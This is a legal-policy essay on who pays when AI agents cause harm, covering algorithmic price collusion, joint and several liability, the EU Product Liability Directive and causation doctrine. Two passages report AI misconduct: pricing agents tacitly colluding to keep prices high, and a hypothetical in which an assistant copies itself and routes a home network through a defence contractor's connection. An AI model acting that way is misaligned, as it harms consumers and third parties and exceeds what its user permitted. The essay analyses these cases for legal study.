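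In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) question how far such results apply to real markets, where firms differ. In their experiments with open-source models, similar agents priced 22% above the competitive level. This markup fell to 10% when the agents differed in patience, and to 7% when they had unequal access to data. Adding more language-model competitors broke up the collusion, as did pairing a language model with a Q-learning program. Pairing a larger model with a smaller one did not, because one came to lead and the other to follow.

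The two teams tested different mixtures of agents, and nobody yet knows which mixture is typical of real shops. Their results are compatible if some differences between agents matter much more than others. Keppo and colleagues' findings suggest that similar agents with similar data pose the greatest risk. That would help competition authorities somewhat, because firms with such similar agents and data may well have bought from the same supplier, and a court could examine that connection.

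### Cases and laws that rely on a link between firms

In its 2016 *Eturas* judgment, the EU's Court of Justice considered whether Lithuanian travel agencies could be presumed to have colluded through a shared online booking system. The system's administrator told them in a message that discounts would be limited to 3%, then built the limit into the software. The Court held that if an agency knew of the message, a national court could presume that it had joined a concerted practice. The agency could rebut this by showing, for example, that it had publicly objected or reported the plan to the authorities. But proof that the administrator had sent the message was not enough by itself to show that an agency knew about it.

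The main US case concerns RealPage, a Texas company whose software recommends rents to landlords. The Justice Department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025) alleges that RealPage collected confidential information from competing landlords, such as signed leases and occupancy forecasts, and used it to recommend rents to all of them. It also objects to a rule in the software that stopped recommendations from falling below a floor but let them rise above a ceiling. Lawyers call this kind of arrangement hub-and-spoke because a central supplier connects firms that may never have spoken to each other.

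The department sued in August 2024 and filed a proposed settlement in November 2025. Its main terms are:

- RealPage may not use competitors' confidential data to recommend a rent, with narrow exceptions.
- It may train its models on confidential data only if the data is at least 12 months old and does not come from an active lease.
- Landlords must be free to reject recommendations, and any limit on price changes must treat increases and decreases alike.
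- A monitor will check compliance for three years, and the judgment will normally last seven.

The settlement needed a judge's approval, but RealPage agreed to comply in the meantime. Newsday reported that the company would pay no damages and admit no wrongdoing. Renters obtained money through separate class actions against RealPage and about 50 large landlords. A federal court in Tennessee has approved settlements in those cases (Strupp, 2026, *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*). Several states are also continuing their own claims, according to Law360's *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims*.

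The federal settlement still allows the software to use competitors' public rents. A critic quoted by Common Dreams called the deal a sham, arguing that fixing prices with public data is still price fixing. That argument is too sweeping if it means landlords may not look at each other's advertisements. But the German stations' margins rose even though their prices were public.

In *Gibson v. Cendyn*, hotel guests sued several Las Vegas hotels that licensed the same pricing software. On appeal, they no longer argued that the hotels had conspired with one another, only that the licences taken together restrained trade. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court for the western states, rejected that claim in August 2025. The guests did not allege that the software shared one hotel's confidential information with another, and the hotels remained free to ignore its recommendations. In the Ninth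 Circuit, licensing pricing software from the same supplier is therefore not enough on its own to show an unlawful restraint of trade.

California's AB 325, in force since January 2026, covers any "common pricing algorithm", meaning one that two or more people use and that draws on competitors' data to influence prices. The law prohibits using or distributing such an algorithm as part of a conspiracy, and coercing another business into adopting its recommendations. It also makes it easier to start a case, because plaintiffs no longer have to allege facts that tend to rule out independent action.

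New York's law, in force since December 2025, covers only residential rents. It applies to software that collects information from two or more landlords, analyses it and recommends rents or lease terms. Landlords break the law if they follow such recommendations knowingly or with reckless disregard. This is easier to prove than a secret agreement, but the law still covers only software that combines information from several landlords.

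### When rivals use separate software

Suppose the two petrol stations buy different programs from different companies. Each program reads the other station's posted price and learns that cuts lead to retaliation, so both programs keep prices high. Unlike in *Eturas*, no administrator has sent a message that an owner could reject. The stations also share no confidential data, unlike the landlords, who allegedly did. New York's law covers only housing, and the programs would not count as common to both stations under AB 325.

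A lawyer might argue that two agents running on the same general-purpose language model share an algorithm, but AB 325 would still require a conspiracy or coercion. Clark and Ershov conclude that in most jurisdictions a firm does not break competition law by independently adopting pricing software. If such software raised prices for drivers, they would have no one to sue under cartel law.

A station owner who knows what the program does is in a weaker position. Fish and colleagues quote Daniel Glad, a Justice Department official responsible for criminal antitrust enforcement, who said in 2026 that "'The model did it' is not compliance." But an owner who understands the program and keeps using it has still not made an agreement with the owner across the road.

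Both stations profit from the high price, so they have no commercial reason to correct it, whereas all three energy firms would have preferred to avoid the transformer blackout.

Some competition authorities can order remedies without proving an infringement. Since 2023, Germany's Federal Cartel Office has been able to do so after a sector inquiry if it finds a significant and continuing disruption of competition. The UK's competition authority has similar powers. These powers don't require an agreement between firms, but they don't compensate anyone for past overcharges, and the authority still has to decide what to order.

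### Proposed remedies and their difficulties

The law could ban pricing rules that support collusion. The case for this, as Clark and Ershov describe it, is that software's rules are written in code, unlike a human seller's intentions. An inspector could find a line that makes a program punish every price cut for five days. But a language model has no such line, and the written instructions in Fish and colleagues' experiment looked harmless.

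Clark and Ershov also suggest that authorities test algorithms in simulated markets before firms use them. Such a test could copy Calvano and colleagues' forced price cut, lowering one seller's price to see whether the program retaliates in a way that keeps prices high. A position paper cited in *How language model agents reshape price competition* (2026) goes further and calls for certification of AI agents that make market decisions.

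The tester would have to decide which rival to simulate, which is the joint evaluation gap that Reid and colleagues describe. The choice matters because, given Keppo and colleagues' results, a program might fail against a close copy of itself and pass against a different program. It is also hard to tell punishment from competition. A shop that matches a rival's sale within a minute may be trying to keep its customers, and a rule that discouraged this could deprive them of the lower price.

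Another proposal is to limit how often sellers can change their prices. If the two petrol stations could reprice only once a day, a station that cut its price by 2 cents would earn an extra €140 before the other could respond. But it would lose €100 on each day of the price war that followed, so two days would wipe out the gain. A longer interval would help little if the price war lasted several of those longer intervals.

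A limit of one price change per day would at least make Q-learning impractical, because 850,000 rounds would take more than 2,300 years. Language-model agents would still be practical, since the 300 rounds in Fish and colleagues' experiment would take ten months.

Austria adopted a milder version for petrol stations in 2011, allowing them to raise prices only once a day, at noon, but to cut them at any time. Drivers could still benefit from quick cuts, but a station could also use them to punish a rival.

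Slower pricing also has drawbacks. PYMNTS's *Between Efficiency and Illegality* points to savings in managing stock and capacity. For example, a hotel with empty rooms at noon can fill them by evening if it is allowed to lower its price. A regulator could instead stop programs from using rivals' prices, which would address the mechanism in Brown and MacKay's model more directly. But this would also stop a shop from automatically matching a competitor's discount, and a capable program might still infer the competitor's price from changes in the shop's sales.

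In 2018, Germany's Monopolies Commission, an independent advisory body, suggested two possible changes to liability if evidence of harm grew. Firms that had broken competition law might have to prove that their algorithms did not contribute, and the law might extend to companies that supply the technical expertise. Both changes would help in a case like RealPage's, but they would not help much against two stations with separate programs, because there would be no infringement.

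Clark and Ershov's most modest proposal is a census of the pricing software that petrol stations use. It would not lower prices by itself, but it would show whether neighbouring stations share a supplier. If many do, authorities could ask that supplier what data it combines, and might find that existing law is sufficient.

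## When several operators cause the same harm, who pays?

If several operators are liable for the same harm, the law can let the injured person collect the whole loss from any one of them, or it can limit each operator's liability to its own share. The choice matters most when one of the operators can't pay.

Suppose the ventilator patient in the transformer case has lost €900,000 and sues the three energy firms. Each firm's agents added the same 150 kW, but the court finds that the firms were not equally careless. The first ignored a warning from the network company, the second never considered other firms' agents, and the third considered them but badly underestimated their number. The court sets their shares of fault at 50%, 30% and 20%. The first firm is insolvent and can pay nothing.

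Courts have some discretion over such percentages. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* that responsibility be allocated by each party's contribution, knowledge, control and ability to prevent the harm. They are writing about regulatory duties in AI supply chains, but the same criteria would suit a damages claim. Here the firms contributed equally, so the division depends on what each firm knew.

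### Dividing the €900,000

Under several liability, the second firm owes 30% of the loss, or €270,000, and the third owes 20%, or €180,000. The patient recovers €450,000 and bears the insolvent firm's half of the loss.

Under joint and several liability, the patient can recover the full €900,000 from either solvent firm. A firm that pays more than its share can then claim contribution from the other. If the two firms divide the insolvent firm's €450,000 in proportion to their own fault, the second pays another €270,000, for a total of €540,000, and the third pays another €180,000, for a total of €360,000.

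The shares can also be equal. *Joint Tortfeasors* (Kornhauser and Revesz, 1998), an economics survey, notes that laws usually set contribution shares either equally or by fault. With equal shares, each solvent firm would bear €450,000.

Each solvent firm pays twice its share of the fault in the first calculation, which seems harsh. The usual defence, which the law firm Kennedys gives in *The consequences of being even 1% liable*, is that leaving an innocent person without compensation would be more unfair.

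### Conditions for joint and several liability

Joint and several liability applies only to parties that are already liable. In an ordinary negligence case, the patient has to show that each firm failed to take reasonable care. If the court decided that only the first firm had been careless, the other two would owe nothing under either rule, and the patient would have a claim only against the first firm, which is insolvent.

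In *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, Hawthorne asks whether negligence is an adequate basis for liability if reasonable care can't eliminate the risk that AI agents pose to third parties. The question is more pressing when several careful firms cause harm together, because a rule for sharing liability doesn't help if none of them is liable. This is the main limit on what the rule can do for interaction harms.

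The harm must also be indivisible. Kornhauser (2013), in *Economic Analysis of Joint and Several Liability*, gives the example of two hunters who fire at a movement in the bushes and hit a person. If either shot alone would have killed the victim, the harm is indivisible and each hunter is liable for all of it. If one hunter wounds an arm and the other a leg, each pays only for the wound he caused.

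The patient's injury can't be divided by load, even if an energy firm argues that the transformer's load divides into blocks of 150 kW, because 150 kW on its own would not have caused a third of a blackout. If one firm's agent had also ruined a customer's water heater, only that firm would owe the price of the heater.

Kornhauser places pollution, where each contribution makes the total damage worse, between these two cases. Agents that deplete a shared energy reserve would probably fall there too.

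Firms that act independently but cause a single, indivisible injury count as joint wrongdoers, according to *Joint and Several Liability and Contribution Laws in All 50 States* (2018), a chart by the law firm Matthiesen, Wickert & Lehrer, last updated in June 2026. This rule has an advantage over cartel law, which usually requires an agreement.

### The divided practice of US states

Matthiesen, Wickert & Lehrer count seven states with pure joint and several liability, 14 with pure several liability and 29 with a rule in between. The count depends on how one classifies the exceptions, and Kennedys lists 15 jurisdictions as pure.

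Many of the mixed systems make a defendant liable for the whole loss only if its share of the fault reaches a threshold. In Texas the threshold is about half, according to ATRA's *Joint and Several Liability Reform*, a summary by a group that campaigns for limits on lawsuits. In the patient's case, only the insolvent firm comes near that threshold. The other two would pay only their own shares, and the patient would again recover €450,000.

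Thresholds are particularly unhelpful when there are many contributors. If ten firms were equally at fault for a blackout, each would have 10% of the fault, far below half. If one firm became insolvent, the patient would lose a tenth of the damages.

In California, a defendant's liability depends on the type of loss. The California Supreme Court has explained that every culpable defendant used to be liable for all the damages, including those for pain and distress. In 1986 voters adopted Proposition 51, which made each defendant liable only for its own share of non-economic loss. Defendants can still be jointly liable for economic losses, which include medical bills, lost earnings and repair costs under Public.Law's *Civil Code section 1431.2*.

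Suppose €600,000 of the patient's loss is economic and €300,000 is for suffering. In California the patient could recover the whole €600,000 but only half of the €300,000, or €750,000 in total. This is the legal background to AB 316, which leaves defendants free to argue about one another's share of the fault.

Alabama has pure joint and several liability but, with few exceptions, no right to contribution. The patient could collect the full damages from the third firm, which was the least at fault and could not pass any of the cost to the second.

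The table compares the results for the same loss. It assumes that the first firm pays nothing and that contribution, where the law allows it, is divided according to fault.

| Rule | Patient recovers | Second firm bears | Third firm bears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several liability | €450,000 | €270,000 | €180,000 |
| Joint and several liability | €900,000 | €540,000 | €360,000 |
| Threshold of about half the fault | €450,000 | €270,000 | €180,000 |
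| California, with €300,000 for suffering | €750,000 | €450,000 | €300,000 |
| Alabama, if the patient collects only from the third firm | €900,000 | €0 | €900,000 |

### The EU's Product Liability Directive

In the EU, the patient may soon be able to claim compensation without proving that anyone was careless. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), the Product Liability Directive, makes manufacturers liable for harm from defective products even if they took reasonable care.

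The Directive covers products that go on the market from 9 December 2026. Its original wording, "after 9 December", would have left products first sold on that day under neither the old directive nor the new one. The Council of the EU's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2025) set out the correction to "after 8 December". Products already on sale stay under the 1985 directive, unless a later software update or the system's own learning changes them substantially.

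Member states must put the Directive into national law by 9 December, and some may be late. The Austrian government had not sent a bill to parliament by 4 December, according to Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026).

The Directive expressly includes software, whether it runs on a device or in the cloud. Under the preamble, the provider of an AI system, as defined in the AI Act, counts as a manufacturer. The only general exception is for free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. Unlike most duties in the AI Act, liability doesn't depend on whether a system is high-risk, so all three energy firms would be manufacturers of their charging agents.

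The company that made the underlying AI model may be liable as well. If an agent's manufacturer builds in a defective model and this makes the agent defective, the injured person can claim from both companies. *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?* (Rossini, 2026) describes gaps in the liability of model developers, which this rule partly closes.

#### Was any of the agents defective?

The patient must still show a defect. Under Article 7, a product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. A court must consider all the circumstances, including the "reasonably foreseeable effect on the product of other products" that people can be expected to use with it.

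This provision applies well to smart homes. Suppose one company's temperature sensor sends a wrong reading, causing another company's heating agent to overheat the boiler. The agent's maker should have expected that sensors sometimes fail, so a court could find the agent defective even if it worked perfectly with accurate readings. If the sensor was defective too, both makers could be liable.

It fits the transformer case poorly because it concerns how other products affect the agent. The rival fleets affected the transformer, not one another's agents, and households in different buildings probably do not use their agents "together".

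The patient's lawyer would do better to rely on the general test and argue that people are entitled to expect a charging agent not to endanger the local power supply when other agents respond to the same price. A firm that pleaded ignorance of the defect would have to prove that even the most advanced accessible scientific and technical knowledge could not have revealed it. But a court might decide that an agent that adds 150 kW to a line with 350 kW to spare is as safe as people are entitled to expect.

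The patient may have an easier claim against the ventilator's manufacturer, even though it had nothing to do with the overload. The preamble to the European Union's Directive states that people are entitled to expect particularly high safety from life-sustaining medical devices, so a court could well find the ventilator defective if it had no adequate backup battery. In the variant where an AI control system was supposed to protect the transformer, the system's supplier would also be an obvious defendant, because Article 7 requires courts to consider whether a product meant to prevent damage failed to do so.

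#### Evidence and presumptions

Articles 9 and 10 make a defect easier to prove. If the patient presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible, a court must order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, as far as necessary and proportionate. Under the preamble, this can include documents the defendant has to compile for the purpose. The three firms might therefore have to produce a readable record of their agents' power use that night. The Directive doesn't harmonise disclosure by third parties, so national law would determine whether the patient could get the network company's load data without suing it.

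A court must presume a defect if the defendant fails to disclose the evidence, if the product breaches a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage, or if it obviously malfunctions in normal use. Once the patient establishes a defect, the court must also presume causation if the damage is of a kind the defect typically causes.

Another presumption is meant for complex technology. If proof would be excessively difficult even after disclosure, the patient only has to show that a defect, or its causal link to the damage, is likely. Under the preamble, the patient doesn't have to explain how the AI system works. Defendants can rebut all these presumptions.

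They would be more useful in a case about one opaque agent than in the transformer case, where household meters already show what each fleet did. The court would still have difficulty deciding whether that behaviour was defective, and more evidence may not settle that.

#### Several manufacturers

If two or more parties are liable under the Directive for the same damage, Article 12 makes them jointly and severally liable. The preamble's example is a defective component inside a larger product, but the article doesn't require the parties to belong to one supply chain. If a court found all three charging agents defective, the patient could recover the full €900,000 from either solvent firm. National law would determine how the firms split the cost.

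One exception covers small software companies. A manufacturer that builds such a company's software into its product can agree by contract not to claim contribution from that company. The injured person can still sue either of them.

Under Article 13, a manufacturer's liability is not reduced when a third party's act or omission also helped cause the damage. If only the second firm's agent was defective, that firm would owe the whole €900,000, even though its rivals supplied two-thirds of the extra load. But if the only defective agent belonged to the insolvent first firm, the patient might get nothing from any of the energy firms. The Directive allows member states to set up compensation schemes for such cases but does not require them to.

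### Claims outside the Directive

Only natural persons can claim compensation under the Directive, so a hospital or network company can't use it to recover its own losses. The Directive covers death, personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), and damage to property or data. It excludes property used exclusively for work and data used for professional purposes.

Purely financial loss or discrimination is not enough by itself for a claim under the Directive. The well-qualified nurse whom an AI agent ranked last could not use it to claim lost wages, and drivers who paid too much for petrol could not use it to recover the excess. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) contrasts the Directive with JPMorgan's position, which leaves customers to bear the losses its AI agent makes. The Directive would not change who bears those losses, because it doesn't cover money that an agent loses.

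#### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

A second EU law, the AI Liability Directive, might have helped some of these people. The European Commission proposed it in 2022 for claims based on fault. According to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission officially withdrew proposal for a Directive*, it would have let courts request evidence from AI providers and presume causation under certain conditions. According to Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025), the Commission announced in February 2025 that it expected to drop the proposal, citing "no foreseeable agreement" among member states. The Commission formally withdrew the proposal that October.

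These provisions would have made it easier to prove that a careless firm contributed to the harm, but they would not have made a careful firm liable. The patient would still have had to prove that the three energy firms were at fault.

The debate has since revived. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called in October for a new liability law, while centre-right members opposed more regulation. In the podcast *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), from the same month, the host says that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's head of technology policy, considers the AI Act sufficient for the risks from autonomous agents. The Act may be sufficient for prevention, but it doesn't give an injured person a right to compensation.

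#### Joint liability for personal data

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already has a rule for several parties. Controllers decide why and how to process personal data, and processors process it on a controller's behalf. Under Article 26, controllers that make those decisions together must agree on who performs which duties, but a person can exercise their rights against any of them.

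Under Article 82(4) of the GDPR, if several controllers or processors are involved in the same processing and are responsible for the damage, each is liable for all of it. One that pays in full can then recover the others' shares. The nurse might be able to use this rule if the hospital and the firm that built the ranking agent both broke the GDPR in handling the application. The nurse could then claim the full loss, including compensation for distress, from either of them.

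For joint liability, the GDPR requires the parties to have taken part in the same processing, whereas the Product Liability Directive requires only that manufacturers be liable for the same damage. The energy firms each handled their own customers' data for their own purposes, so Article 82(4) would not make them jointly liable.

### How the rules affect firms' behaviour

Kornhauser and Revesz use a model of two firms that dump waste at one landfill to compare the incentives. Suppose reasonable care means that each dumps no more than 10 tonnes, and one firm considers dumping an eleventh. This would save the firm €60 but increase the expected damage by €100. Under joint and several liability, it would owe the whole extra €100, because the other firm was careful and owes nothing, so it has no reason to dump the extra tonne. Under several liability, it would owe only its share by weight, 11/21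 of €100 or about €52, and would gain about €8 by dumping it.

This advantage disappears under strict liability, where firms pay whether or not they were careless. If both firms can pay, the two rules give the same incentive. In Kornhauser and Revesz's model, that incentive is too weak because damage rises faster than the amount of waste, so each extra tonne from one firm also increases its neighbour's bill. The Product Liability Directive falls between negligence and strict liability, because a firm that took every precaution can still be liable, but only if its product was defective.

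#### Monitoring partners and suing the rich

Kornhauser observes that joint and several liability can turn one firm into another's insurer. A firm that may have to pay for its partner's mistakes has good reason to check the partner's safety tests and finances. In the recruitment case, the builder of the ranking agent could refuse to connect it to a licence register whose operator had no insurance.

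The energy firms have much less opportunity to do this, because they didn't choose one another. They could try to agree on a common limit for charging, but they would want legal advice first, because an agreement between competitors on how much electricity their customers may buy could breach cartel law.

The rule also encourages lawsuits against rich defendants, who can pay the whole judgment even if they had only a small part in the harm. Kornhauser and Revesz calculate the effect for a $100 claim against two equally culpable defendants, with a 50% chance of winning against each. Under several liability, the claim is worth $50 on average. Under joint and several liability, it is worth $75 if the two outcomes are independent, because the plaintiff recovers the full $100 by winning against either defendant.

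Under joint and several liability, a defendant with a small share of the fault can expect to pay more than that share. If one defendant is 25% at fault and the other 75%, their expected payments are $31.25 and $43.75. The first bears a third as much fault as the second but expects to pay about 71% as much.

Both effects disappear if the plaintiff will either win against both defendants or lose against both. The transformer case may be close to this, since the firms' agents did much the same thing and a court might well reach the same conclusion about all of them. A court is more likely to reach different conclusions about the companies in a supply chain, because each did a different job.

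#### Over-deterrence and insurance

Liability can discourage useful activity as well as careless activity. According to 2011 testimony to the Pennsylvania General Assembly, suppliers stopped selling materials to the makers of pacemakers, heart valves and other implants. Their legal costs far exceeded their revenue from these sales, even though courts were not finding them liable. Congress passed a law in 1998 to protect the supply.

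The witness opposed joint liability, and the example is at least partly about the cost of defending lawsuits, but it is still a reasonable warning for AI. An organisation that offers a licence register for free gains little from an AI agent's queries, and might block agents altogether if each one could draw it into a lawsuit.

Insolvency complicates the incentives further. Suppose the third energy firm has assets of €300,000. Under several liability, it expects to owe €180,000 and still has €120,000 to protect. Under joint and several liability, it could owe far more than it owns because the first firm can't pay, so it may see little point in costly precautions. Kornhauser and Revesz call this a "domino" effect and conclude that neither rule is better in every case when firms' assets are limited.

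Compulsory insurance would help under either rule. If every firm had enough cover for its own share, the patient could recover the full €900,000 even under several liability, but would have to bring three claims instead of one. Under joint and several liability, an insurer also has to estimate what other firms' agents might do and whether those firms could pay. That risk is hard to price when the insurer doesn't know which other agents will be involved. The Directive adds to the insurer's uncertainty by prohibiting national caps on a manufacturer's liability. It also requires the Commission to report by December 2030 on the availability of product liability insurance.

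### Should the coordinating agent's developer pay first?

Srinivasan offers the presumption against the coordinating agent's developer as one of three possible rules, alongside joint and several liability and division by fault.

Suppose company X's agent arranges home oxygen deliveries for a patient. It asks company Y's agent when the current supply will run out, and Y's agent answers "3/4", meaning 4 March. X's agent passes "3/4" to company Z's ordering agent, which reads it as 3 April. The oxygen runs out and the patient is injured. Each date format is normal in some countries, so Y and Z can both say their agents worked properly.

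The presumption is attractive here. X's agent chose the other two and saw both messages, and X could have required an unambiguous date. The patient could sue one company without first reconstructing the exchange. X would also have a good reason to keep records, which it would need to rebut the presumption or to claim contribution from Y and Z.

It would also settle an unclear point in the Product Liability Directive. A manufacturer is liable for a defective component if it connects the component to its product or agrees to the connection. According to the directive's preamble, a manufacturer doesn't agree merely by making a connection technically possible or not prohibiting it. If X's agent found Z's service on its own, X could argue that it never agreed to the connection, and the patient could reply that X's own product made it. Srinivasan makes a similar point about American law, which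 treats components as parts that someone selected in advance.

The proposal leaves "primary responsibility" undefined. If the term only meant that X had the largest share of the fault, the patient would still have to show that X was liable, and might recover only that share. The presumption would be more useful if it made X pay the patient first and claim contribution afterwards, as the insurer of a self-driving car does in Great Britain.

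Even then, the developer may be the wrong party to hold liable. If a care company bought X's agent and connected it to Z's service itself, the care company had more control over that choice than X did, and X should be able to rebut the presumption by proving this. If X were a start-up with few assets, the patient would also need Y and Z to remain liable, so the presumption works better as an addition to joint and several liability than as a replacement for it.

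Companies could avoid the presumption by designing systems without a clear coordinator. X's agent might pass the whole task to Y's, which passes it to Z's, and each would coordinate only the next step. A law could presume that every company that delegates a task is responsible for what follows, but the patient would then again have to sue several companies that blame one another.

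## What if no one can show which agent caused the harm?

A claim over harm from AI agents can fail even when the harm is real and the defendants can pay. The injured person may not know whose agent caused it. It may be clear what each agent did, but no single contribution was necessary because the others were enough to cause the harm. Or the causes may be clear, but nobody was careless. These problems need different remedies, and better evidence solves only the first.

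### Five firms and one transformer

Suppose two more energy firms join the original three. The five fleets draw 150 kW each and the homes draw 650 kW, for a total of 1,400 kW on a transformer with a limit of 1,000 kW. Removing any one firm's fleet would still have left a load of 1,250 kW, and the transformer would still have failed. Under the but-for test, then, none of the five firms caused the blackout, and each could prove its defence with household meter readings.

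American courts faced a simpler version of this problem a century ago. The Petrie-Flom Center (2022) at Harvard describes a case in which a railway company's fire and another fire were each enough to cause all of the plaintiff's damage. The court still treated the railway's fire as a cause, because otherwise the company could have avoided liability by arguing that the other fire would have done the same damage.

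Section 27 of the American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law Third, Torts*, an influential summary of US injury law, adopts this result. Read literally, it covers only cases where each of several acts would have caused the harm alone. That leaves out the energy firms, because one firm's agents would have brought the load only to 800 kW. An official comment extends the section to conduct that is not enough to cause the harm alone but is more than enough when combined with other people's conduct. In the comment's example, three people independently lean on a car parked at the edge of a mountain road, and any two of them would have pushed it over.

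Wright (2001) compares the Restatement's tests with a more general one called NESS, for "necessary element of a sufficient set". Under NESS, an act is a cause if it was a necessary part of some set of actual conditions that was enough to produce the result. The homes' 650 kW and three firms' 450 kW make 1,100 kW, which is enough. Removing any one of those firms leaves 950 kW, which is not enough. The same is true of any three of the five firms, so all five are causes. The families cooking dinner are causes too, since every sufficient set needs their 650 kW, but NESS does not determine whether anyone was at fault.

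The puzzle can arise even with three firms. Strictly, a court compares what a careless firm did with what a careful firm would have done, and a careful firm would probably have staggered its charging rather than stopped it. Suppose a careful firm's load would have peaked at 100 kW. If one of the three firms had been careful, the total load would have been 1,050 kW instead of 1,100, and the power would still have gone out. No firm's carelessness was therefore a but-for cause, although each firm's whole load was. Under NESS, all three firms again count as causes, because the load would have been 950 kW if everyone had been careful, and an extra 50 kW from each of any two firms is enough to push it past the limit.

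Weigand, a lawyer who urges restraint in replacing the but-for test, objects that causal sets can make people liable for conduct that was neither necessary nor sufficient for the harm. The five firms' conduct fits that description. But under the but-for test, adding two more careless firms to the original three would free all five from liability, which is harder to defend.

Even if a firm was a cause of the harm, the patient must still prove fault or a defective product to hold it liable. It also matters whether the other causes were wrongful. Sebok's *Damages* discusses a newer Restatement provision that makes both parties liable for all or part of the damages when two wrongful causes act at the same time. The provision deals separately with cases where one cause is wrongful and the other innocent. If only one of the five energy firms was careless, it could argue that the four blameless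 firms would have put the patient in hospital anyway.

### How many agents were there?

Whether anyone was a but-for cause can depend on whether a court counts firms or household agents. Suppose each firm's 150 kW comes from 50 household agents that draw 3 kW each. In the original three-firm case, each firm was a but-for cause, but no single household agent was, because the load without it would still have been 1,097 kW. Under NESS, every household agent is a cause, because the base load and 117 agents make 1,001 kW, which would not be enough if any one of those agents were removed. Section 36 of the Restatement then excuses trivial contributions, which might cover one car charger but would hardly cover a fleet.

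*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026), which examines what the law should count, opens with a story about a user who lets Claude speed up a slow home internet connection. Claude makes 17 copies of itself, consults a GPT-based service and works with some cheap Qwen agents. Three months later the FBI arrives, because the home network has been using a defence contractor's connection. The Qwen agents no longer exist, and nobody claims the agent that approved one of the changes. The Claudes could be counted as one agent, since they began as identical copies, or as 18, since each had its own task and memory.

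Arbel and colleagues distinguish "thin" identification, which connects an AI's action to a human principal, from "thick" identification, which picks out the AI agents themselves as lasting units with coherent goals. Thick identification is meant to ensure that a penalty falls on the agent that misbehaved.

Thin identification would usually be enough to compensate an injured person, as long as the law specifies who is responsible for the agents. If firms are responsible, the ventilator patient has three or five defendants, and a firm can't make its contribution look smaller by splitting its fleet into more agents. If households are responsible, as the agents' principals, the patient has 150 defendants in the three-firm case.

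The U.S. Supreme Court's *Paroline v. United States* (2014) shows how a court might treat many small contributors to a harm. A woman sought nearly $3.4 million from one of the thousands of people who had possessed images of her childhood abuse. Nobody could prove that her losses would have been smaller without him. The Court refused to hold him liable for all of her losses and told the trial court to use its judgment in setting an amount that reflected his part. The case concerned a criminal restitution statute, so it doesn't settle how courts should treat ordinary injury claims.

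However, injury law has similar examples. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Supplemental Brief for the United States*, filed in the same case, cites an 1879 decision that held a boarding-house owner liable for sewage in a stream, even though other homes and large hotels had contributed to the smell. The department argued that a court can treat a small contributor as a cause without making it pay for everything. Under that approach, each of the 150 households would owe €6,000 of the patient's €900,000, and the patient might spend much of that money collecting it.

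Arbel and colleagues think holding humans liable will not be enough, because people often can't predict or monitor what their agents do. They propose the "A-corp", a company that humans own and AIs run. It could hold property and be sued, and a digital certificate would link its official acts to the company. Agents need money and computing power to pursue their goals, so the AIs in charge would have a reason to avoid damages and to exclude agents that might squander the company's assets.

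This depends on agents responding to financial loss much as firms do, which nobody has tested at scale. A certificate also works better for contracts than for accidents, because an agent must show it to borrow money but can break into a network or overload a transformer without showing it. For the energy firms, the A-corp would replace five known defendants with five others that might have fewer assets.

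### When the agent is unknown

Arbel and colleagues point out that a court can't assess anyone's negligence until it knows which agent acted and who sent it. Suppose two care companies carelessly let their agents delete entries from a patient's medical record without human approval. One agent deletes a penicillin allergy, and a nurse then gives the patient penicillin. The record shows the deletion but not which company's agent made it.

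#### Two hunters

In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters fired at a quail in the direction of a third man, Charles Summers. One pellet hit his eye and another his lip. Both hunters had been careless, but nobody could tell whose shot had hit the eye. The Supreme Court of California made each hunter prove that he was not responsible, and since neither could, each was liable for the whole loss. If Summers had had to identify the shooter, both hunters might have avoided liability.

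Under the American Law Institute's draft of the same rule, the injured person must sue everyone whose wrongful conduct created the risk, prove that at least one of them caused the harm, and be unable to prove which. The case of the two care companies fits the rule well. If one of them had required human approval for deletions, that company would have done nothing wrong and the rule would not apply to it. If agents from forty careless companies had access to the record, the patient would have to sue all forty companies, including any that were abroad or had closed.

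In another shooting case, a judge of the Supreme Court of Canada gave a different reason for shifting the burden of proof. The judge reasoned that a wrongdoer who has also damaged the victim's ability to prove who was responsible should have to clear himself. This reasoning may fit AI agents better than it fits hunters, because a company can choose whether its agents leave a usable record.

#### Market share

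The Supreme Court of California's *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980) extended the hunters' rule to a much larger group. Judith Sindell alleged that DES, a drug her mother took during pregnancy, had given her a tumour. About 200 companies had made DES from an identical formula, and decades later nobody could tell which of them had made her mother's pills. Only five of those companies were involved in the appeal, so the one that made the pills might well not have been among them.

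The court therefore used each company's share of sales to estimate the probability that it had made the pills Sindell's mother took. If Sindell sued the makers of a "substantial" share of the DES her mother might have taken, each would owe its market share of the damages unless it proved that it could not have made those pills. One company had already left the case by showing that it began making DES after Sindell was born. The court later rejected a 10% share as too small. It also confirmed that plaintiffs cannot recover the share of companies missing from the suit, so a plaintiff who sued the makers of 90% of the drug would recover at most 90% of the loss.

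Justice Richardson objected in dissent that a company could have to pay even though it had probably played no role in the plaintiff's injury. The majority's answer was that, over many cases, a company's total payments would roughly match the harm it did. A company with 20% of the market would pay a fifth of the damages in every case, rather than all of the damages in a fifth of the cases.

Dividing liability by market share requires interchangeable products and many similar injuries, and cases involving AI agents rarely have both. Two agents that run on the same model can have different instructions, tools and permissions, and in the penicillin case the permissions made the deletion possible. It is also unclear what would count as market share. A company might have most of the users but only a few agents with access to medical records.

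The closest match to DES would be a flaw in the model itself, which every copy shares. But then the patient could usually sue the company that made the model and wouldn't need market shares. Market shares would matter mainly if several firms had sold nearly identical agents built on the model and its maker was out of reach, for instance because it had released the model for free outside any commercial activity.

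#### Shares of a risk

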